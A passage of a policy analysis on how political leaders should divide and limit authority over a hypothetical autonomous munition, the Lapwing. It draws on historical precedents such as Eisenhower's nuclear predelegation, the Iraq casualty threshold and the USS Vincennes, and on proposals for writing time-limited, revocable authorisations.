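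## Dividing authority between political leaders and commanders

If the minister lets 6th Brigade unlock the Lapwing's autonomous mode, the brigade commander will choose the search areas, the hours and the number of munitions, and the software will select which vehicles to attack. The minister remains responsible for the results, so must decide which choices to keep, which to delegate, and how far down the chain of command they may be delegated.

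### Delegating to officers and to software

In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver set out an influential theory of delegation, borrowing an idea from economics. Civilian leaders (the "principal") rely on the armed forces (the "agent"), who know more about how to do the job. The leaders can't see everything the armed forces do, and the armed forces may want something slightly different. Officers "work" when they do what the civilians would want if they had the officers' knowledge. Otherwise they "shirk", so a general who puts great effort into fighting a larger war than the president wanted is shirking.

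Civilians can monitor the military closely, through inspections and detailed reports, or loosely, relying on journalists, legislators and rival services to report problems. Close monitoring takes up their time and slows officers down, so it is most useful when civilians and officers want different things. Officers consider how likely civilians are to notice shirking and to punish it.

Some of this no longer applies when software takes over part of the task. The Lapwing's classifier won't stretch its orders to win promotion, and the threat of a court martial can't deter it. Its attacks can still differ from what the minister wanted, because the engineers described the targets badly or the camera picked up something they never considered. Monitoring also changes, because testers can run the same program on ten thousand pictures before a launch, which is more testing than any colonel would accept,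 but can't observe it at all after a launch under jamming.

An officer can also question an order that no longer makes sense. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American military lawyers Cherry and Johnson compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines, which is free to act within its commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement. Both do operate within limits, but a commander also relies on the Marines to notice when an order no longer fits the situation, for instance because refugees have filled the road. The Lapwing will spare the refugees' vehicles only if its classifier recognises them as civilian.

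The manufacturer's engineers are also agents, and neither the minister nor the commander directs them. In the June 2026 memorandum, the president told agencies to use contract clauses to prevent companies from disabling or materially modifying AI systems the agencies rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Such clauses may stop a supplier from overriding the military after delivery, but the choices its engineers made earlier remain in the weapon.

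### Why some authority must be given beforehand

Political leaders can't reserve the decision to fire some weapons for themselves, even if they want to, because there is too little time to consult them. A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is close. A ship's radar 10 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at a height of 3 metres when it is about 20 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in about 67 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 20 seconds if it flies at 1,000 metres per second.

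The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, their interceptor averages 600 metres per second, and they need 5 seconds to confirm that the radar track is real.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it reaches the ship | 67 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time until it is 5 km away | 50 seconds | 15 seconds |
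| Interceptor's flight to that point | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Confirming the track | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| **Left for a decision** | **37 seconds** | **2 seconds** |

A captain can decide within the 37 seconds a slower missile allows, but nobody could find a minister, explain the situation and get an answer in that time. If four of these missiles arrive together, the captain has about nine seconds for each. When a missile allows only two seconds, even the captain has too little time to decide and must have switched the defences to automatic before it appeared. The political leader therefore has to delegate authority to the captain before the ship sails, and the captain has to delegate it to the software before the attack.

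The Lapwing doesn't have this problem, because its crew has minutes or hours before a launch. If no person is involved later, the reason is jamming rather than speed. An officer who asks for authority in advance "because modern war is fast" should be able to produce a table like this one for the specific weapon.

### Eisenhower and nuclear weapons

In May 1957 President Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him. A Soviet attack might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could give an order, and an enemy who knew that only the president could order retaliation would have a reason to strike Washington first.

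The rules depended on where the weapons would explode, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Over the high seas and in the upper atmosphere, commanders could fire almost automatically at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles. Elsewhere they had to "make every effort" to consult the president first, as far as the survival of their command allowed. If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad and the president could not be reached, a commander could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but could strike Soviet territory only if the United States was also under attack.

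A February 1957 draft limited the size and number of nuclear weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president, according to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to warn crews of manned forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The authority ended as soon as someone could reach the president or a successor.

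Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions for years. Burr (2001) describes a 1958 meeting at which he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and he asked the deputy defence secretary to meet them and make sure they were of "one mind" about what the instructions meant. He didn't want them to pass the authority down, for example to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval.

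No commander ever used the authority, and Kennedy and Johnson kept it. In 1998, sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of the arrangement still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). This record is weak evidence that the rules were safe, because the attack they were written for never came. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a consultant, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that communications between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of every day, and that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had passed similar authority to officers below him. If so, losing contact with Washington, a condition meant for a catastrophe, happened every day, and the authority had spread beyond the people Eisenhower picked.

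The Lapwing's autonomous mode has a similar condition, the loss of the radio link, which might happen daily on a heavily jammed front. Before a minister agrees to delegate authority "when communications fail", someone should count how often the link failed last month.

### The number 30 in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, political leaders had to approve air strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians, though sources differ on the number. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, told Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) that any strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, or from President Bush. Human Rights Watch gives the threshold as more than 30. Common Dreams' *how many civilian deaths are acceptable* (2009) quotes a senator's question that used the figure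 50.

The rule presumably existed because such strikes could do political damage and Rumsfeld couldn't review every bomb. It changed what planners did. In January 2003 they had about 300 targets above its threshold, and they altered the bombs, fuses and angles of attack until only about 25 remained, according to Garlasco. Many of these changes probably saved lives, but some may only have moved an estimate from 31 to 29, and the computer models behind the estimates used out-of-date population figures.

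Political leaders almost never refused strikes sent to them for approval. Garlasco said they approved all of them except those on a hotel and a ministry where foreign journalists were staying. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up* quotes a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn in which an Air Force general reports at least 50 requests and no refusals. The threshold was useful mainly because planners tried to stay below it.

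The threshold also missed much of the harm. It applied to planned strikes, but Colonel Gary Crowder, a senior officer in the centre that ran the air wars, told Salon in 2007 that most civilian deaths occurred when troops under fire called for help and nobody had time for a formal estimate. The threshold was also based on the number of bystanders and did not account for the quality of the intelligence. None of the 50 or so strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 killed the intended person. The Pentagon removed numerical cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reports.

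A threshold for referring autonomous attacks to the minister has to apply to all the attacks an authorisation allows, added together. If it applied to each strike separately, no Lapwing attack would ever be referred to the minister, because a single munition hits only one vehicle. But if civilians return to the strip and only 2 per cent of the traffic is military, 200 attacks would hit about 68 civilian vehicles.

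### Cyber operations

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012, and The Guardian published the secret text the following year. The directive required specific presidential approval for cyber operations likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States or harm to its foreign policy. The government had little experience with such operations, and an attack on a foreign network could spread further than intended or ruin another agency's spying. The process let other departments object, but critics complained that it was so slow that opportunities were lost.

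In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. The Pentagon's top lawyer, Paul Ney, said in a 2020 speech that the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations.

The military then acted more often. The Washington Post reported that during the 2018 congressional elections, US Cyber Command blocked internet access at a Russian company that ran influence campaigns on social media. The command's head later told senators that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. None of these operations is publicly known to have caused the kind of crisis that PPD-20 was meant to prevent. But almost all such operations are secret, so the public would probably not hear about the ones that nearly went wrong.

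Wider delegation was easier to defend in the cyber case because leaders expanded it after several years of seeing what the operations did, and because some of the effects were temporary. A company that loses its internet connection, for example, can get it back within days. The Lapwing has neither advantage when it first reaches the troops, which is a reason to start with narrow authority and widen it as leaders gather evidence.

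### Air and missile defence

Air defenders call the right to order an attack "engagement authority". A regional headquarters normally keeps it while ships and batteries have time to ask permission, and passes it to them when they don't. Commanders also use three settings to control how freely crews may fire. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. A commander can change the setting within minutes as friendly aircraft enter or leave the area.

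On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing thirty-seven sailors. The captain had the authority to defend the ship, but its Phalanx gun wasn't in automatic mode, and the crew never fired. American commanders afterwards stressed that captains didn't have to wait for an attacker to fire first.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from a nearby airport used by both civilian and military planes. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computers recorded that it was climbing. The captain had about four minutes to decide whether to fire, and he acted within his authority when he did.

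In both cases the captain was the right person to decide, since nobody in Washington could have done it in time. But having that authority didn't give either captain an accurate picture of what was happening. After the Stark, leaders concluded that captains should act sooner, which may have made the second mistake more likely. The Patriot shootings of 2003 followed a similar pattern, with the system on a setting suited to a heavy missile attack while the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

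### What should decide who decides

These precedents suggest five things to consider before delegating authority. The most obvious is **the time available**, which is the time left before it is too late to act, minus the time the crew needs for everything it must do first. If that is too short for a telephone call, a leader must either delegate authority in advance or forgo the defence.

Estimates of **the harm if the decision is wrong** should cover the whole authorisation, because many small mistakes can add up to more harm than a leader would have accepted. The estimates should also include a bad case in which all the weapons share a fault.

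**Reversibility** can mean being able to stop an action before it takes effect, as with Eisenhower's manned bombers, or to undo the effect afterward, as with a severed internet connection. It can also mean only being able to prevent a repetition, which is the most anyone can do with a Lapwing under jamming.

**The risk of escalation** depends more on where a weapon strikes than on its size. In May 2026, two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member, according to *Βρετανία* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Russian jamming may have disrupted their autonomous systems, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. The accident did not lead to war, but a brigade commander is poorly placed to judge whether the next one would.

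The last consideration is **whether the leader could foresee the action when granting the authority**. Eisenhower's instructions described particular attacks, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States, so that commanders wouldn't apply the instructions to a minor clash. With autonomous weapons, the leader has to foresee what the software might do as well as what the enemy might do. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that people must be confident AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Permission for one use shouldn't cover a similar use that the leader never imagined.

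### Sorting some uses of autonomous weapons

The table applies these considerations to six cases. The entries are judgements, and a country with different enemies might make different ones.

| Use | Time to decide | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Escalation risk | Foreseeable? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against incoming missiles | Seconds | Usually one aircraft | No | Low in open war, higher in peacetime | Yes | Captain, with authority given beforehand |
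| Jamming small drones over a base at home | Seconds or minutes | Usually a lost drone | Mostly | Low | Yes | Base commander, with authority given beforehand |
| Lapwing's autonomous mode over evacuated farmland | Hours before launch | One vehicle per munition | Not under jamming | Low in an existing war | While the traffic estimate holds | Minister permits the area, brigade commander chooses launches |
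| The same mode over a market town | Hours before launch | Many civilian vehicles | Not under jamming | Moderate | No | Minister, who should normally refuse |
| Radar-hunting drones sent across a border before a war | Hours or days | Radar crews, possibly a war | Only while a link works | High | Partly | Head of government |
| Autonomous attacks near an enemy's nuclear forces | Varies | Potentially catastrophic | No | Extreme | No | Head of government, with a person confirming every target |

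The risk of leaving the ship's gun in automatic mode depends on where the ship is and whether there is a war. In the open ocean during a war, the captain can do so with little risk. Near a busy airport in peacetime, the same setting could cause another disaster like the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655. Political leaders can't take part in the engagement, but they can decide at what level of threat a captain may switch to automatic.

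An invasion would be harder to classify. The army might ask for permission to use the Lapwing's autonomous mode if an enemy crosses the border and the brigade can't reach the capital. Time would be short, and the enemy would already have escalated if the report of an invasion was true. A minister could copy Eisenhower's approach by specifying which kind of attack qualifies, keeping the munitions on the country's own side of the border and ending the permission once communications return. But the roads on that side would probably be full of citizens trying to leave, so the permission would need to exclude those roads, even though the enemy's trucks would be using them too.

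### Central control against delegation

One argument for central control is that political leaders know things commanders don't. A brigade commander knows the front, but probably not that diplomats are meeting the enemy that evening or that an ally has threatened to close its bases. Authority also tends to spread once leaders delegate it, as it reportedly did in the Pacific. And people prepare more carefully when a superior will review their work. According to Salon, after an American strike killed about 288 people sheltering in a Baghdad bunker in 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf personally reviewed every proposed target and reportedly called some off.

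Delegation makes more sense when there are many decisions. If 6th Brigade wanted to launch 40 Lapwings a day and the minister spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take ten hours. The minister would soon approve everything, and would then be blamed for decisions they hadn't really made. An enemy could also stop the brigade from attacking by jamming its link to the capital.

A rough calculation helps to separate the cases. Asking the minister is worthwhile if

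*c* × *w* > *q* × *m*

where *c* is the number of wrong engagements the review would prevent, *w* is how many destroyed military vehicles the minister would give up to avoid one, *q* is the chance that the enemy leaves during the wait, and *m* is the number of military vehicles the attack would otherwise destroy. Suppose the minister sets *w* at 10, there is a 30 per cent chance that a column of trucks will leave, and the attack would destroy 18 of them. Waiting then costs 0.3 × 18, or 5.4 military vehicles on average. If the review would prevent one wrong engagement, it is worth 10 and the commander should ask. If it would prevent only 0.2, because the minister has the same day-old traffic report as the commander, it is worth 2 and the commander should go ahead.

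The formula leaves out escalation, which can outweigh everything else, and *w* is a political judgement that no officer can make. The formula still shows why a review that never leads to a refusal or a change is hard to justify. In the Iraqi case, almost all the benefit came from what planners did beforehand. A minister could get a similar benefit by delegating the decisions and then examining a random tenth of them in detail, without telling the brigade which ones.

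Software also makes the choice less stark than it was for human crews. Gunners ordered to be cautious will each interpret the order differently, but when a minister sets a stricter attack threshold, every Lapwing applies it. A leader can therefore control an important part of each attack without being consulted each time. The disadvantage is that the setting stays the same when the situation changes, whereas a good gunner might adapt. This suggests that leaders should keep the few general choices, such as the vehicle types, the threshold and the kinds of area in which troops may use the autonomous mode. Commanders would then choose the hour, the place and the number within those limits, and could always be stricter. The evidence for this division is limited because it comes from a handful of cases, several of which are still partly secret.

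Officials may also face pressure to delegate whether or not these conditions hold. Vincent reports that in his November 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth required officials to record delays and refusals as a risk and wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection. Drone defence is one of the better cases for delegation because time is short and many mistakes destroy only a drone. Neither reason applies to the Lapwing, so its supporters would need a separate argument for the same delegation.

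### American doctrine and the new command

The US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, has a chapter on the future that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News. At present, a person starts an action and the machine carries it out. Commanders would remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever tool they used. An appendix warns that automation can't replace human thinking.

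A commander who monitors attacks has less control than one who decides on them, even if the responsibility is the same. Suppose the software starts an attack every 20 seconds and an officer needs a minute to check one. The officer can examine a third of them, and the rest go ahead unless something looks wrong at a glance. The older process, as Cherry and Johnson describe it, gives people more chances to object. The president and defence secretary shape the aims and the rules of engagement. Staff then confirm that each target is lawful, compare weapons and estimate civilian harm, and a commander approves, changes or rejects the attack. For targets that appear unexpectedly, forces follow a faster version of these steps. In its autonomous mode, the Lapwing reduces much of that faster version to a single classification.

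Adding more human review doesn't guarantee a good decision. Bloomberg News reports that an estimated 120 children died in a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which the Pentagon said it would investigate. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), an American strike on a school in the Iran war allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the error. If these accounts are correct, a person who approves a target needs current information as well as the authority to reject the target.

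The doctrine states that AI-assisted decisions need clear ethical guidelines but leaves others to write them. Doctrine also doesn't authorise any particular commander to use an autonomous weapon. Political leaders can therefore still decide how much of this future they want, provided they treat the chapter as a proposal and don't let repeated use make it the default.

The reported plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command do not clearly give its commander the right to order attacks. In the American system, that right normally belongs to the commander responsible for a region, such as Europe or the Pacific. Hegseth presented the new command as one that would build and provide autonomous capabilities across the armed forces, according to The Korea Times. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command's approved mission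 includes integrating industry and the forces to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems.

If the command only trains Lapwing crews and sends them to a regional commander, a leader can treat them like any other unit. If it also runs its own operations, the officer who built the weapon and argued for its budget would decide when to use it, and would have an interest in seeing it succeed. According to the National Law Review, the Senate committee's version of the defence bill would create a similar command that also has authority over operational testing. One four-star officer would then oversee the building, testing and supply of autonomous weapons, although the provision may not become law.

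Hegseth also wants to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. He was talking about buying and adapting equipment, which frontline units often do know best. But adapting an autonomous weapon can change whom the weapon attacks. A unit that is allowed to retrain its own classifier overnight has some authority over targets, even if everyone regards the change as procurement reform. Leaders who approve such reforms should state which software changes a unit may make on its own.

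### Promises of human control

After President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

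The two parts of Bessent's account would affect the Lapwing differently. A rule about major military actions would hardly affect it, because hitting a truck isn't one and a crew has to launch the munition anyway. A rule about every military decision might prohibit its autonomous mode, unless marking an area on a map counts as human involvement. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account makes clear which rule applies. Either rule would at least discourage a system that launched an offensive on its own, which is probably the case that worries both governments most.

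In a much narrower earlier agreement, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The agreement only partly covers the table's last row, since a conventional drone could destroy a nuclear missile launcher without anyone deciding to use a nuclear weapon.

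In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. Al Carns, as armed forces minister, had told the newspaper that Britain must be able to remove the human from the process when necessary, because its enemies wouldn't accept the same limits. He also said this was consistent with existing policy, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. TecnoAndroid reports that the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February.

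Officials were considering a change, as the reports said, but there is no public sign that Britain has made one. In March the ministry still said it had "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Britain has since changed prime ministers. In a recent answer to parliament, the defence readiness minister, Luke Pollard, said that humans must be involved in using weapons that detect, select and attack targets, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

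Carns may also have been right that his remarks fitted the policy. The 2022 text requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which doesn't have to mean that a person chooses each target. One lawyer could argue that when jamming has cut the link and civilians have left, a crew that marks the area and launches the Lapwing is involved enough, while another could argue that someone has to see the vehicle. British ministers could settle this for their own forces without changing the policy, by saying in advance which reading they intend so that commanders don't have to guess.

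## Writing the authorisation: limits, expiry and withdrawal

The Lapwing's crews receive the minister's approval as a written order, which they must apply in the field without being able to ask anyone who was at the meeting. "Take care near villages" doesn't tell them what to do differently, and nobody could later check whether they had done it. "Mark no area within 2 kilometres of an inhabited building on map 4" is much better because a crew can follow it, an inspector can compare it with the areas the crew marked, and the minister can increase the distance to 5 kilometres.

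### Area, duration and targets

The minister has to limit two areas: the strip of farmland where 6th Brigade may use the autonomous mode, and the largest area a crew may mark for one munition. The second limit is easy to forget, but it largely determines how much the crew can know about what the munition will meet. Deveraux describes an artillery shell that American forces fired in Iraq in 2003. Each of its two submunitions searched a circle about 150 metres across for armoured vehicles. A marked area of 4 square kilometres is more than 200 times the size of that circle. A forward observer can watch the whole circle, but nobody can watch all 4 square kilometres at once. But if the marked area is too small, an enemy column may have left it before the munition arrives.

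Duration also covers both the length of a flight and how long the permission lasts. In the invented briefing, the brigade commander saw a 90 per cent chance that civilians would stay away for 14 days, and the chief tester put it at 60 per cent. If the chance of their return is the same every day, the tester's figure implies about a 90 per cent chance that they stay away for three days (0.6 raised to the power 3/14), which matches the commander's figure for the full 14. The minister could therefore allow 14 days but require intelligence staff to confirm the traffic estimate every three days.

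The order can list the targets the munition may attack or those it may not. Deveraux prefers to forbid particular targets and let commanders judge the rest. One of his examples is a ban on attacking people, or wheeled military vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones. For the Lapwing, that ban would rule out trucks and leave mainly tanks and other tracked vehicles. A list of permitted targets seems safer for this weapon, because an omission from it would let an enemy vehicle escape, while an omission from a list of forbidden targets could lead to a farmer's death.

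Deveraux also imagines munitions that attack a supply convoy only if they detect three or more vehicles together. If the Lapwing's mistakes were independent, software that misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 100 would misidentify all three vehicles in a group only one time in a million. But three grain lorries at harvest time probably look alike to the software, so the protection would be much weaker. The munitions would also not attack any enemy truck that drives alone.

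### Numbers, civilians and communications

A limit on the total number of munitions caps the harm from the whole permission, but a separate limit is needed on how many can be launched before anyone sees what the earlier ones hit, in case they all share a fault. The chief of defence recommended batches of five, but a brigade could launch eight batches in a morning and still comply. If the pictures arrived a day late, 40 munitions could attack the wrong vehicles before anybody knew. The order should forbid the brigade from launching a batch until it has pictures of what the last one hit. If heavy jamming delays the pictures, this rule might limit the brigade to five launches a day, perhaps when it most needs more.

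"Mostly free of civilians" needs a number too. Suppose the minister will accept two civilian vehicles hit in 200 attacks, or 1 per cent. If *m* is the military share of the vehicles in the area, the error rates from the picture trial give

share of attacks that are wrong = 0.01(1 − *m*) ÷ [0.95*m* + 0.01(1 − *m*)]

This stays at or below 1 per cent only while *m* is at least 0.51. The crew can therefore count the vehicles in the latest survey pictures and not launch if the civilian ones outnumber the military ones. A minister who would accept only one in 200 needs a military share of about two-thirds. A single picture with four vehicles is weak evidence either way, so the count should cover several passes of the survey drone.

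Even in a mode designed to work without communications, the authorisation should require that the crew have some way to receive an order to stop, such as a field telephone, whether or not anyone can reach the munition. It should also require the confirmation mode whenever the radio link works, because crews may otherwise leave the quicker mode on all day. It has to define a lost link as well, for instance as three failed test messages in five minutes.

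### Starting, stopping and lapsing

The order should name, by post, the few people who can start an attack, and should allow far more people to stop one. If a nervous corporal halts launches without good reason, the brigade loses a few hours, and it can reduce that delay by requiring a senior officer to review each halt quickly. Lifting a halt after a civilian death should be harder, and should require approval from someone who has no stake in the next launch.

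Events that suspend use have to be ones a crew or headquarters can observe, such as a strike on a civilian vehicle, a munition outside its area, or two munitions that nobody can account for. A condition such as "if the risk becomes unacceptable" leaves the decision with the people under most pressure to continue. Commanders will report these events more readily if a suspension doesn't look like an accusation. Deveraux similarly says that an investigation need not end with the army firing a commander or an operator.

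Because the Lapwing destroys its own recording, the crew must keep most of the record: the software version, the marked area, the survey pictures, the time and the officer who approved the launch. They should also log launches they decided against. If they have logged none after two weeks, the limits may have had no effect.

If a permission has an end date, it won't continue just because nobody remembered to cancel it. The people who want to continue must make their case again, using newer evidence. Engineers could enforce the date with an unlock code that expires, so that the permission ends even if jamming blocks a message cancelling it. But the code might expire while the crew is under attack, so the minister should decide beforehand whether anyone may extend it.

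Attacks can continue after a minister withdraws the authorisation. If a halt takes ten minutes to reach every crew and a Lapwing can fly for 20, one launched just before its crew receives the order may still attack up to half an hour after the minister gives it.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before sending out a machine that will act too fast, too slowly or too far away for a person to supervise. This is a military version of the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

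Devitt suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each country:

1. a general description of the machine, including its sensors and weaknesses
2. the terrain, weather and other conditions in which the commander can rely on it
3. the missions it may carry out, and their limits
4. the laws and policies that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. who is responsible for which behaviour, including what the manufacturer designed and what the commander authorised
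7. safety procedures
8. plans for damaged machines
9. records for a later review

An ordinary order is most likely to lack the fifth item. If a Lapwing crew reads that the minister accepts two civilian vehicles being hit in 200 attacks, they know why they are counting lorries and can apply the rule sensibly to a case its author did not foresee.

The directive is meant to keep a person responsible by having them make the decision in advance, when they have time to think. On Devitt's account, people are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and can act on their intentions. An officer watching 40 machines may meet none of these conditions. Devitt therefore wants commanders to work through scenarios in simulation beforehand, with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. The simulations would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that a person can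 follow them. The officer who signs would need to know the machine in detail, while senior leaders would need a summary of its main decision points.

How the commander reaches the decision matters as much as the signature. A patient's care directive, for example, carries more legal weight after good, sustained conversations with doctors than after a single one. Devitt argues that a commander who receives partial information, chosen to suit someone's agenda, can't be morally responsible for what follows. A minister who signs after one polished briefing is in a similar position, although the minister can demand another briefing.

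The obvious objection is that nobody can foresee the circumstances in which the machine will act, and Devitt cites medical evidence for it. Care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is a lot of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that commanders can restrict a machine to a few functions whose behaviour they can plan for, and that, unlike a patient, it won't change its mind or depart from what they authorised.

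The first half of that reply is stronger than the second, because restricting the machine does leave less to foresee. But a machine that can't depart from its instructions will carry them out even when changed circumstances have made them outdated. In a hospital, doctors and often a relative can interpret the patient's wishes at the bedside, whereas nobody can do this for a Lapwing under jamming. In Devitt's scheme, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive. But the Lapwing can't detect from its camera images that those scenarios left out a road full of refugees, and Devitt acknowledges that software may never reliably recognise when its own readings are untrustworthy.

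The directive therefore suits some weapons better than others. One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship, because little is likely to change before it arrives. For the Lapwing, the best answer to the objection is a permission that expires soon and covers a small area. A clause forbidding whatever the order doesn't mention also helps, but only with surprises that people notice before launch.

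### Two American sets of principles

In 2021 CNAS published seven principles for using autonomous weapons, written by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Deveraux draws on them in a January 2026 monograph for the Army War College, which groups its own principles under four headings: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

| Subject | CNAS | Deveraux |
|---|---|---|
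| Knowledge | Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon knows enough about it, the target and any civilians nearby | Operators hold a formal qualification, and one organisation owns the training |
| Authority | A responsible human chain of command decides to start every attack | The level of command depends on the weapon and the theatre |
| Limits | The chain of command sets them | Staff also complete a checklist covering flight paths, areas, targets and time without human contact |
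| After launch | The weapon may finish the attack without supervision | The same, if trained and certified staff planned it |
| Mistakes | Commanders act on signs of misbehaviour and investigate any unintended attack on civilians | Units report and investigate incidents, and share the lessons |

Both put the decisive human act before the launch. CNAS states most directly that an attack meets the American standard of appropriate human judgment if it follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Its example is an air-dropped weapon that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. They strike within seconds, so supervising each one would take 40 operators. This argument is convincing when somebody has already chosen the group of vehicles, but less so for a Lapwing, which may search for 20 minutes and find something nobody chose.

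The knowledge requirement does more to protect civilians in that case. If the latest traffic survey is a day old, the person authorising a launch arguably doesn't know enough about who is in the area, and CNAS's own principles would then rule out the launch.

Deveraux is more useful to a staff officer writing an order, because a checklist produces terms that somebody can inspect. But he also argues that commanders need less certainty about targets when the enemy is overwhelming a position. Many ministers would agree, since soldiers' lives are at stake. A minister who disagrees should say in the order that no emergency widens the target list, because a commander may otherwise reasonably assume that an emergency does. Neither set of principles includes an end date for the permission itself.

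### Treating delay as a risk

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 uses conditions and time limits to speed up approval. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, so that troops can use a system while others finish the longer-term documentation, ExecutiveGov reports. Officials must also reuse relevant clearances and test results from other services and agencies. Each approval step has a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to appeal to higher levels.

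An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If officials don't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the defence secretary's office. This is much safer than automatically approving unanswered requests.

The memorandum concerns fielding and leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. The four obstacles it targets are permission to connect to networks, radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews, all of which come before anyone uses the equipment against a drone. This is easy to miss because the memorandum's title refers to "employment" and officials must document any denial of "requested c-UAS employment", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement. A separate policy,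 signed in December 2025, gives commanders in the United States discretion to defend their airspace, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. The memorandum therefore requires an official who refuses to clear a jammer to explain why, but it probably doesn't cover a commander who decides not to switch the jammer on one night.

There is a good case for requiring explanations. A base that waits eight months for a radio frequency is poorly defended in the meantime, and usually nobody has to take responsibility for that. Written reasons also tell the requester what to fix. The task force's spokesman, Adam Scher, defends the rule as "treating administrative delay as risk" in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

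But the rule also makes it harder to refuse. An official who refuses has to sign an explanation and draws the attention of a task force whose job is to get these systems into use. The harm from a bad approval comes later, and often to somebody else. Officials also know their superior's view, since Hegseth wrote in a July 2025 memo on drones that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", Fox News reports. An official with a clear objection will probably still refuse, but one with a justified though vague worry is more likely to approve with conditions and hope they hold.

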